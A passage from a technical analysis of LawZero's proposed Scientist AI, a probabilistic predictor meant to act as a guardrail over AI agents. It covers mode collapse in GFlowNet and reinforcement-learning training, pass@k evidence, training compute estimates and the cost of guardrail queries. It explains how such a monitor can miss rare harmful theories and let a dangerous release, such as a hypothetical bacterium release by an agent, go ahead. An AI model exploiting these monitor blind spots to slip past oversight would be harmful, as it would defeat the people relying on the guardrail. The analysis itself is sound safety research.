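During training, a network can stop proposing a good theory it has found, or propose it so rarely that it never affects an answer. This matters most when the theory is improbable but predicts harm. Suppose an AI agent is about to release a modified bacterium into farmland. Theories with 99% of the posterior probability predict no damage, and one theory with the remaining 1% gives lasting damage a 50% probability. The posterior probability of damage is 0.5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% should block the release. If the network never proposes the 1% theory, the guardrail's estimate is zero and the release goes ahead.

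### How little the loss rises

Let m be the total posterior probability of the theories a sampler omits, and suppose the sampler is otherwise exact. It then proposes each remaining theory 1/(1 − m) times as often as it should. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so

KL(q ‖ p) = −ln(1 − m)

For m = 0.01, this divergence is about 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A sampler with only two equally probable theories has almost the same divergence if it proposes one of them 57% of the time instead of 50%. Correcting either error would lower the loss by about the same amount, but the 57% error would rarely change a guardrail's decision.

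Learning from samples minimizes the forward divergence, which averages over the correct posterior instead. If the sampler draws the 1% theory once in a million samples, the forward divergence is about 0.08 nats, which is eight times the reverse divergence but still small.

### Zero loss with half the posterior missing

The trajectory-balance loss, which compares a GFlowNet's probabilities with the scores, may not rise at all when theories are missing. Suppose four theories have scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. The correct normalizing constant Z is their sum, 0.10, and the posterior probabilities are 30%, 20%, 40% and 10%. A network proposes only the first two theories, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and has learned that Z is 0.05. The loss is zero if Z times the probability of each proposal equals its score:

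0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

The network therefore has zero loss on everything it proposes, although it is missing half the posterior, including the most probable theory. If its developers could fix Z at its true value of 0.10, the loss on each of its proposals would be (ln 2)², or about 0.48, and they would know something was wrong. But in real problems, Z is a sum over too many theories to compute.

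Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 plan that more compute makes the system more likely to get close to the single optimal solution. That does not hold for this network while it trains only on its own proposals, because the loss gives it nothing to correct.

Hu and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds when the source of the training proposals gives every possible text some probability. In their language-model experiments, they mixed ordinary proposals, old ones from a replay buffer and *tempered* ones. Tempering changes the network's probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 2, for example, replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the network picks one of two options once in a million times, this raises the rate to about once in a thousand. A theory that depends on three such choices goes from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 10⁹, which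 is still too rare to turn up in most training runs.

### More right answers, fewer solvable problems

The closest large-scale evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where language models also learn from scores on their own proposals. A program typically gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers evaluate the trained models with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

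An invented example shows why k matters. Before training, a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Afterwards it always solves the first and never the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 50%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they tested Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1-8B before and after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on problems with images gave similar results.

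In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The original models' successes were mostly not lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning by hand on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

They also tried generating 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8, which improved pass@k slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large k. Raising the sampling temperature after training, until the trained model's outputs were as random as the original's, did not close the gap either. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on reasoning written by a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k tested, which fits the earlier contrast between learning from samples and learning from a score.

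Later work has partly confirmed this. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same problem. The trained model started well ahead, but the original had overtaken it by 16 attempts. On one problem, the trained model produced the same proof 16 times. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the fall in pass@k "frequent" and write that models often lose skills they had before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, claiming in its title gains beyond the original model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained for much longer would overtake the originals.

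### Why rare answers disappear

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the reverse divergence and multiplied by a strength β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what perfect training with this penalty would produce. The best possible model gives an answer y the probability

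π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model and R the reward. At a commonly used strength of 0.001, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more probable by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If two answers have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the original model, so a rare correct answer stays rare whatever the value of β.

Actual training can do worse than this. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for writing "1" or "2". After training with the ordinary method, the model produced only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs, usually the number the original model preferred. Hu and colleagues had earlier asked a model for random integers up to 100. Reinforcement learning made nearly all the answers valid but left them heavily skewed. With GFlowNet training, the divergence from an even distribution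 fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. This is an easier test than finding theories, since there are only about a hundred possible answers.

Researchers disagree about the penalty's role. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because the best possible model gives every answer a probability above zero. But a probability as small as 10⁻⁴³ is no use to a guardrail. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the reverse divergence, which rises little when a model ignores part of its target. In their tests, a penalty of strength 0.1 helped preserve diversity, but Yue and colleagues found that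 one of strength 0.001 lowered pass@128.

If π_ref is the prior, R is the logarithm of the likelihood and β is 1, the formula makes π* exactly the posterior, so a theory with a posterior probability of 1% keeps that probability. A lower β would favor the leading theory. For example, if two theories have equal priors and posterior probabilities of 99% and 1%, setting β to 0.1 would reduce the second theory's probability to about one in 10²⁰. Developers of a Scientist AI can therefore choose an objective whose optimum includes every theory, but they still have to get the network to generate them all.

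### Matching the rewards instead of maximizing them

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the trajectory-balance loss to long chains of reasoning. It trains a model to sample answers from a distribution set by the rewards and the original model, and a small extra network estimates Z. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. PPO is another standard reinforcement-learning method.

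| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

FlowRL did not always beat GRPO. On the AMC 2023 competition, the smaller model solved 54.5% of problems with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. The mathematics figures are averages over 16 attempts per problem, so they don't show whether the model lost the ability to solve some problems altogether. On a programming benchmark, FlowRL's pass@16 was 56.3%, compared with 52.3% for GRPO and 49.5% before training.

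These results show that a loss designed for sampling can compete with standard reinforcement learning on models of useful size. They are weaker evidence that the model samples in the right proportions. Zhu and colleagues found that long texts made training unstable, so they divided each text's log-probabilities by its length. This also changes which distribution has zero loss. Suppose the original model considers two 1,000-token answers equally probable, and their rewards differ by 0.01 after FlowRL's rescaling. The better answer should then be 1.16 times as probable as the other, but the division raises that factor to about 10⁶⁵. This does little harm when answers are simply right or wrong, but a posterior sampler with this loss would almost never sample theories that are only slightly worse than the best one.

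FlowRL also trains mainly on the model's own recent samples. Zhu and colleagues use the reverse divergence because they can sample from the model but not from the target. A theory that the model never samples would stay missing, as in the four-theory example.

### Different words and different theories

Measures of diversity can go up while the number of distinct theories goes down. "Smoking causes heart disease" and "heart disease can result from smoking" state the same theory in different words. "A gene causes both smoking and heart disease" is a different theory, under which giving up smoking would not reduce the risk of heart disease.

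GX-Chen and colleagues measured several kinds of diversity in a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model. They also tested their remedy, MARA, which adjusts the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers become equally probable.

| Model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
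| MARA, forward penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After GRPO, answers varied more in wording but less in meaning. MARA increased the number of distinct kinds of answer, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so part of the increase could be chance. MARA would also be the wrong target for a posterior, because it would make a 5% theory as probable as a 60% theory if both counted as good.

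Other measures come closer to comparing the content of the samples. Zhu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge how different the solutions to competition problems were, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. Kruszewski and colleagues counted the proof steps and previously proven theorems that each model used. Models with more variety in these had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. But proofs that use different theorems still establish the same result, and a guardrail needs theories that make different predictions.

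Even if theories were counted perfectly, the loss of an important one could go unnoticed. Kruszewski and colleagues use the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is each item's share. If ten theories have 9.9% each and an eleventh has 1%, the index is 2.34, and losing the eleventh lowers it only to 2.30.

Paraphrases can also distort the posterior. If every text gets the full score of the theory it states, a theory with 100 phrasings gets 100 times the weight of an equally good theory with only one. Developers can avoid this by dividing each theory's prior among its phrasings. But they would need to tell which texts state the same theory, and checking every proposal would take compute too.

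### What the remedies add in compute

Most of the remedies take little extra compute per training step. Kruszewski and colleagues' method, α-DPG, has a setting α that shifts the loss from the forward divergence at 0 to the reverse divergence at 1.

| Remedy | Texts generated during training | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts per problem, tested by Yue and colleagues | 32 per problem instead of 8 | None |
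| FlowRL | 8 per problem, the same as GRPO | A three-layer network to estimate Z |
| α-DPG | 512 per step, the same as the methods it was compared with | None, because the same texts give an estimate of Z |
| MARA | The same batch as ordinary training | A recalculation of the rewards |

The main texts of these papers do not give GPU-hours, so the number of generated texts is the best available measure of compute. Going from 8 to 32 attempts roughly quadruples the work of generating and processing texts, and it was one of the less effective remedies. Reusing old texts reduces the number of new ones needed but requires a correction for their age. Without that correction, the smaller FlowRL model's average accuracy was 26.7% instead of 35.6%, not far above the 23.0% it had before training.

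The main drawback of preserving diversity with α-DPG was lower accuracy on the first attempt. At α = 0.25, the model had the best pass@256 of all the methods tested, but its first-attempt accuracy, though higher than the original model's, was lower than GRPO's. Kruszewski and colleagues also had to cap the largest rewards because training without a cap was unstable at α of 0.5 or below. *SAGE* (2026), which modifies the reference model in the penalty, reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

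All these methods start from a pretrained model and try to preserve answers it already gives. A theory the model almost never proposes could require many more texts. Kruszewski and colleagues generated 512 texts in each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in total. If all of them had been attempts to explain one observation, a theory that the model proposes once in a million attempts would have had about a 10% chance of appearing.

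## How large would the training run be next to a language model's?

A network that learns from scores has to generate text during training, which next-token pretraining does not require. The extra compute depends on how many explanations the network generates for each piece of data, how long they are, and how many training steps it needs to give accurate answers. Whether the total is "about the same" as a language model's also depends on which parts of the language model's training one counts.

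### What ordinary training takes

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). When a language model processes a token, which is a word or part of one, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so pretraining takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs

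6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts such figures into money by assuming that pretraining reaches 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. The example takes about 6.7 million GPU-hours on H800 chips at 25% of their peak speed, which costs $10 million to $20 million. Bengio's figure of billions of dollars for a full-scale Scientist AI therefore implies a far larger run or a lot of spending on other things.

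Frontier developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, and its share of the compute varies widely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Two tenfold increases from R1-Zero's share would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the pretraining compute.

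Some developers may already spend more than half of their training compute after pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a secondhand account on a marketing blog, says Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that it spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model. The newsletter SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training. Neither source gives a FLOP count, and Epoch AI estimates a range when companies disclose too little.

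Researchers also disagree about how reinforcement learning's share of the training budget should change as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes from experiments that pretraining is the better use of a small budget, and that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining always gets the largest share, and reinforcement learning's best share first rises with the budget and then falls. The size of "ordinary training" may therefore change while LawZero is still developing its method.

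The fair total to compare against depends on whether the Scientist AI would replace a complete frontier system or only act as a guardrail for one. Bengio wants to train the Predictor without reinforcement learning, so a replacement could use the compute that would otherwise go to reinforcement learning. If the Scientist AI were a guardrail, a company would have to pay for both systems.

One could also compare research budgets. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explains that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a large run. They have had years to test algorithms for language models, but a new training objective would need many experiments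 of its own.

### A rough estimate of the extra compute

Suppose a Scientist AI and a language model each have P parameters and train on the same statement of S tokens. The language model processes the statement once, which takes 6PS FLOP. For the Scientist AI, the Explainer writes K possible explanations of L tokens each. To keep the estimate simple, let the Explainer and the Predictor be the same network. Each explanation then takes

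- 2PL FLOP to generate,
- 6PL to train on, and
- 6PS to train on the statement again with this explanation in the context.

The accounting for ordinary reinforcement learning in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same 2 FLOP per parameter for each generated token and 6 for each training token. Dividing the total by 6PS gives the compute relative to pretraining:

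K × (8PL + 6PS) / 6PS = K × (1 + 4L/3S)

For a statement of 30 tokens, about the length of a long sentence, the ratio is:

| Explanations per statement | 30 tokens each | 100 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 22 |
| 16 | 37 | 87 |

One short explanation per statement would roughly fit Bengio's expectation of a similar cost. Four explanations of 100 tokens would not, if the comparison is with pretraining alone. Adding reinforcement learning to the language model's side changes the picture:

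| What counts as ordinary training | 1 explanation of 30 tokens | 4 explanations of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.3 times | 22 times |
| Pretraining plus R1-Zero's share of reinforcement learning | 2.2 times | 21 times |
| Pretraining plus an equal amount of reinforcement learning | 1.2 times | 11 times |

The choice of comparator can therefore turn a doubling into near equality, but it cannot rescue the more expensive design.

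A developer with a fixed budget would have to make the network smaller or use less text. At a ratio of 22, the compute for the 100-billion-parameter model above would train a Scientist AI with about 4.6 billion parameters on the same text. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) studies the same trade-off in reinforcement learning. With total compute fixed, training a larger network means generating fewer texts or making fewer updates. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report how they divide compute among generating texts, learning from them and scoring them, because the total doesn't show this split.

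The number of explanations needed depends on how good the Explainer is. If it generates the best explanation 1% of the time, four attempts have about a 4% chance of including it, and 69 attempts have about a 50% chance. With 30-token explanations, 69 attempts take 161 times the compute of pretraining. Early in a run from scratch, most explanations would be useless because the Explainer would have had little training.

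### What the estimate leaves out

The formula omits contextualization, the step that turns raw text into records of who said what. If a language model of the same size reads every token and writes a new version of similar length, contextualization takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, or two thirds of the compute of a pretraining run. A smaller model would need less, and developers could reuse the result in later runs. The added details about sources and dates would also make the training text longer.

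The estimate leaves out several uses of compute. Each explanation may need more than one evaluation, because the Predictor has to assign probabilities to the latent statements and the system may draw their truth values several times. Training also has to cover questions about harm and about the effects of releasing an answer, and attention takes extra compute on long texts.

The FLOP count also understates the time needed on the chips. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of the chip idle, so Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning reaches only 5–20% of peak speed. The midpoint of that range is half the midpoint of the range for pretraining. If a Scientist AI's whole training run were equally slow, 22 times the FLOP would take about 44 times the GPU-hours.

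The ratio would also be lower if each explanation served several statements, because the network would write and learn it only once. With R statements per explanation, the ratio would become K × (1 + 4L/3SR), so ten statements per explanation would reduce it from 22 to 5.8. That much sharing is plausible for explanations such as "this newspaper is unreliable", which bear on many claims. But the ratio cannot fall below K this way, because the Predictor still has to process each statement once with each of its explanations.

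An Explainer with a tenth of the Predictor's parameters would only lower the ratio from 22 to about 19. It would save 90% of the compute used to write explanations and learn to write them, but the Predictor would still have to read the explanations and learn from them.

Explaining only some of the data might shrink the training run the most. If 10% of statements received four 100-token explanations and the rest received none, the average ratio would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 21.8, or about 3.1. However, Bengio and colleagues require training to provide gradients on unobserved facts across all the domains in the dataset. A small sample of statements could cover every domain, but it's unclear how well the Predictor would generalize to latent statements it never trained on.

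### Experiments that add reasoning to pretraining

Several research groups have trained language models to infer the unwritten reasoning behind ordinary text, which is the closest existing counterpart to what the Explainer would do. Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024), an early example, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to produce "thought tokens" that helped it predict pretraining text.

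Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat such reasoning as a latent variable. They started with TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini, a much more capable model, generated the missing background and reasoning for each passage, adding 2.3 tokens for every original token. TinyLlama then trained on the combined text for 8 billion tokens, or about five passes.

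| Training text, 8 billion tokens in each case | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The original pages with added reasoning | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The added reasoning was worth more than 16 times as much new text. This supports the argument that inferring latent variables saves data, but the comparison equalizes only the number of training tokens and leaves out the compute that GPT-4o-mini used to write about 1.1 billion of them. That would have added about 5% to the training compute if GPT-4o-mini were the size of TinyLlama, and more than four times the training compute if it were a hundred times as large. GPT-4o-mini also contributed mathematical knowledge that TinyLlama lacked, and a Scientist AI trained from scratch would have no such teacher.

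In a second experiment, TinyLlama wrote most of the reasoning itself, after training on a smaller set of examples written by GPT-4o-mini. It wrote four candidates for each passage. The program weighted them by importance sampling, as DINGO does for black holes, and picked one at random in proportion to the weights. With more candidates, the chosen ones follow the model's own posterior more closely. Ruan and colleagues then trained the original TinyLlama on the chosen reasoning and used the resulting model to write better candidates. Its mathematics scores improved over at least three such rounds.

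The FLOP accounting above gives a rough estimate for one round, which used 1.92 billion tokens of web pages. Writing four candidates takes about 37 billion FLOP per parameter, scoring them takes 52 billion, and two passes of training take 78 billion. The total of 167 billion is about 15 times what one pass of ordinary training on the same pages would take. Three rounds would take about 44 times as much as that one ordinary pass.

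This experiment is a useful test of posterior inference on text because the weights are meant to represent a distribution over explanations, not just the best one. It also shows that a handful of candidates can be enough to make progress. But a chosen line of reasoning can help a model predict a web page without being true, and mathematics benchmarks do not measure whether the probability assigned to that reasoning is right.

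### Rewarding thoughts that predict the next word

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task. The model writes a chain of thought before predicting a token, and receives a reward if it gets the token right. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace this yes-or-no reward with a measure of how much the thought helped:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

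Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts the token without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2. This reward can be computed from any text, so nobody has to label answers.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 200 steps on 170 million tokens. For each document, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens. They estimate that this took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, or 35 times as much text. With each document (about 1,660 tokens on average) as the statement, the formula K × (1 + 4L/3S) gives a ratio of 42. This ratio is higher mainly because the formula counts generating a thought and training on it separately.

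| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B | Text used | Compute, as tokens of ordinary training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 34.2% |
| Ordinary, same text as RLP | 170 million | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Ordinary, same compute as RLP | 6 billion | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million | 6 billion | 43.4% |

RLP did better in this comparison, which is fair by the standard that matters most here. Using more compute on each document worked better than training on more documents, at least for a small model that had already learned a great deal from ordinary pretraining. RLP also outperformed *Reinforcement Pre-Training* at equal compute, averaging 42.9% against 35.7%.

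Other results in the paper do not control for compute. In the main comparison, both methods trained on the same billion tokens, so RLP used far more compute. RLP scored 36.0% and ordinary training scored 30.9%. After both models received the same later training, the scores were 42.5% and 39.9%.

On a model with 12 billion parameters, the comparison favoured RLP on compute as well. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a version of Nemotron-Nano that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and gave it 250 million tokens of RLP. It averaged 61.3%, against 42.8% for the version that continued to 20 trillion tokens. If RLP again took 35 times the usual compute, it used the equivalent of about 9 billion tokens of ordinary training, while the other version used 200 billion. After both versions received the same further training, the gap narrowed to 68.1% against 65.3%, so RLP may have taught the model some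 things early that it would have learned later anyway.

Cutting the number of thoughts per document in RLP from 16 to 4 lowered the average score from 42.2% to 41.4%, so a quarter of the generated text gave about 90% of the improvement. Shortening the thoughts lowered the average much more, to 38.9% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and to 24.7% with a limit of 512, which is well below the score before any RLP. This suggests that K could be small for the Scientist AI but L might have to be large, although latent statements may be shorter than free-form reasoning because each one only has to state a possible fact.

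The figure of 35 also depends on rewarding only one token in each document. The 200 steps rewarded about 102,400 tokens, and each took as much compute as ordinary training on almost 59,000 tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that RLP could in theory apply to every token. With 16 separate thoughts of 2,048 tokens for each token in the text, the formula gives about 44,000 times the compute of pretraining. Nobody would train a frontier model that way, and a Scientist AI would explain statements rather than tokens. But if its developers wanted long explanations, they would have to be almost as selective about which statements it explained in training.

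RLP also has a different target from a Scientist AI. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two thoughts, and the correct token has a probability of 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. Averaging over the thoughts gives 0.5, as marginalization requires. RLP instead averages the logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of 0.4. Drawing two thoughts and averaging their probabilities before taking the logarithm raises the figure to about 0.45, and it approaches 0.5 with more draws. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that RLP's objective is a lower bound of this kind. The model can also raise its reward by always choosing the first thought, but a posterior should include both if both explanations remain plausible.

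*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares training in separate stages with a unified procedure that merges midtraining, a late form of pretraining, with reinforcement learning. It counts the compute for generating texts as well as for learning from them. On tests of generalization, the unified procedure gave the best accuracy and coverage at almost every budget. The paper also plots the results without the compute for the pretraining that both procedures share, because including it makes differences hard to see. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and two later procedures take 2 and 6, the totals differ by only about 4%, although the second procedure takes three times as much compute as the first.

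All of these models had ordinary pretraining first, which made their early explanations useful and kept total compute low. A Scientist AI trained from scratch could perhaps do something similar by first learning to predict communication acts and adding explanations near the end. If it used four 100-token explanations per statement only in the last tenth of training, total compute would again be about 3.1 times that of pretraining. It is an open question whether the Predictor would still learn to separate what is true from what people say, since it would have spent most of its training on what people say.

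### How many training steps?

The ratios so far compare equal amounts of text. They do not determine how much text and how many steps a network needs before its probabilities are close to the posterior. For language models, developers can forecast the answer from smaller runs, because the loss usually follows a power law:

loss(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, E is the loss of a perfect forecaster, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. If α is 0.3, for example, the gap between the loss and E halves each time the compute increases tenfold.

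A forecast for the Predictor would need to concern errors in probabilities, which fall more slowly than the excess loss. Suppose a statement has a posterior probability p and the Predictor's answer is off by a small amount ε. The excess log loss is then approximately

ε² / (2p(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, an error of ten percentage points adds 0.02 nats to the loss and an error of five points adds 0.005, so halving the error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. If α is 0.3, that takes about 100 times the compute, and cutting the error from ten points to 2.5 takes about 10,000 times. If α is 1, each halving takes only four times the compute. There is no published value of α for a Predictor, because LawZero has not yet reported training one at several sizes.

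As with the omitted 1% theory, the average loss barely rises when the Predictor is wrong about a rare disaster. If it answers 0.01% when the true probability of harm is 0.1%, the loss rises by only about 0.0014 nats.

Bengio and colleagues define a more suitable quantity, the share of questions on which a Predictor is overconfident after a fixed amount of training. The Predictor meets their standard of caution if this share is at most some number ε. A plot of the share against compute would give T for any choice of ε. But calculating the share requires the exact posterior, which is available only for small problems. On natural text, researchers can measure how well the Predictor forecasts what people write, but a Predictor could do this well and still be wrong about which of their claims are true.

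### Curves that level off

Reinforcement learning is a useful comparison because it also learns from scores. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how it improves with compute. They found that an S-shaped curve fits better than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, the model solves 45.5% of problems after 2,000 GPU-hours, 57.6% after 16,000 and 60.4% after 100,000. Doubling the compute from there would add only about 0.3 percentage points.

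Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also gave a good forecast of the results at 45,000. Learning from a score can therefore be predictable once researchers have found a stable method.

The ceiling depended on the method, however. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small compute budgets had lower ceilings and would fall behind at larger ones. Early success by a small Scientist AI could therefore be misleading, although Khatri and colleagues show that fitting the whole curve can help identify such cases.

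A Predictor's accuracy could also have a ceiling. If it is still off by three percentage points on typical questions however long it trains, no value of T will meet a limit of half a point. The GFlowNet that had zero loss while missing half the posterior is an extreme example. Bengio and colleagues rule out such a ceiling by assuming that the error shrinks to zero.

Ordinary pretraining may help raise the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, in models with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning had a higher ceiling after pretraining on more tokens. The models were tiny, but the result is a reason to doubt that score-based learning from scratch would follow the same curve as score-based learning that starts from a language model.

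Predictions for much larger runs are less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most researchers never reach the flat part of the curve, and that a simpler law, with equal gains for each doubling of compute, fits their data about as well. Both laws reliably predicted mathematics results at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but did worse on coding and planning. Their predictions diverge widely at much larger amounts of compute, because the simpler law has no ceiling.

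LawZero would need to extrapolate much further. Ordinary pretraining of a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter example takes 100 times as much, and a frontier model takes even more. Epoch AI says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, but it expects that developers have made reinforcement learning substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. A first Scientist AI might likewise use far more compute than later versions.

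Even a reliable curve for reinforcement learning would not show how posterior error changes with compute. Khatri and colleagues measured the average share of correct answers over 16 attempts. As the experiments on pass@k showed, this share can rise while a model stops finding some correct answers it used to find. Researchers can come closer to measuring posterior error with the amortized samplers in the sciences, because they can compare them with MCMC. In the gravitational-wave problem, the network's estimates were still less precise than MCMC's after the longest training run, but we can't tell from that one gap whether ten times the compute would close it.

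## Are queries cheap once the network is trained?

Amortization is worthwhile only if each later query takes little compute, however large the training run is. Proponents expect most queries to be fast, but their designs also include slower methods that can take many thousands of passes through the network instead of one.

### Counting the passes

The 2026 design has two modes, named after Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast intuition and slow reasoning. In "system 1" mode, the Predictor answers directly in one pass. In "system 2" mode, the system averages over the Explainer's latent statements. If each statement can depend on the ones before it, drawing truth values for five statements takes five passes, and a sixth pass answers the original question given those values. Ten sets of five statements therefore take 60 passes, plus the work of writing the statements.

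Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is an increase of about 0.69. If the increase reaches a chosen limit, the system withholds the answer. Each check therefore takes two harm queries in addition to the original query.

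| How the system answers | Predictor passes |
|---|---|
| Directly, without a guardrail | 1 |
| Directly, with a guardrail | 3 |
| Averaging over ten sets of five statements, without a guardrail | 60 |
| The same, with both harm queries averaged in the same way | 180 |

In the 2026 design, releasing an answer can change the probabilities of future events but not those of past events or theories. If the latent statements are about the past or theories, the system can therefore draw their truth values once and use them for both harm queries. This lowers the last figure in the table from 180 to 130.

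Some forecasts take more queries because they affect what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast q raises this to 0.1 + 0.5q. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 20%. A system that starts at 10% and keeps feeding its answer back into the question gets 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% and 19.4%, so it needs four extra queries to get within one percentage point. The design requires forecasts to remain correct after publication where possible, but it doesn't specify how to find them.

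The guardrail in the 2025 plan would also estimate the risk under each of several plausible interpretations of a safety rule, so five interpretations could take five times as many harm queries. It would reject questions whose premises are almost impossible, which means first estimating the probability of those premises.

Counting passes overstates the compute, because software can store the network's intermediate results for the context and reuse them. For example, with a 2,000-token context, two 30-token harm questions and 20-token statements, a direct check processes 2,060 tokens. Each set of five statements adds about 260 tokens to the context's 2,000: 100 to write the statements, 100 to evaluate them and 60 to ask both harm questions again. Ten sets bring the total to about 4,600 tokens, a little over twice the direct check, even though they take 70 passes instead of two.

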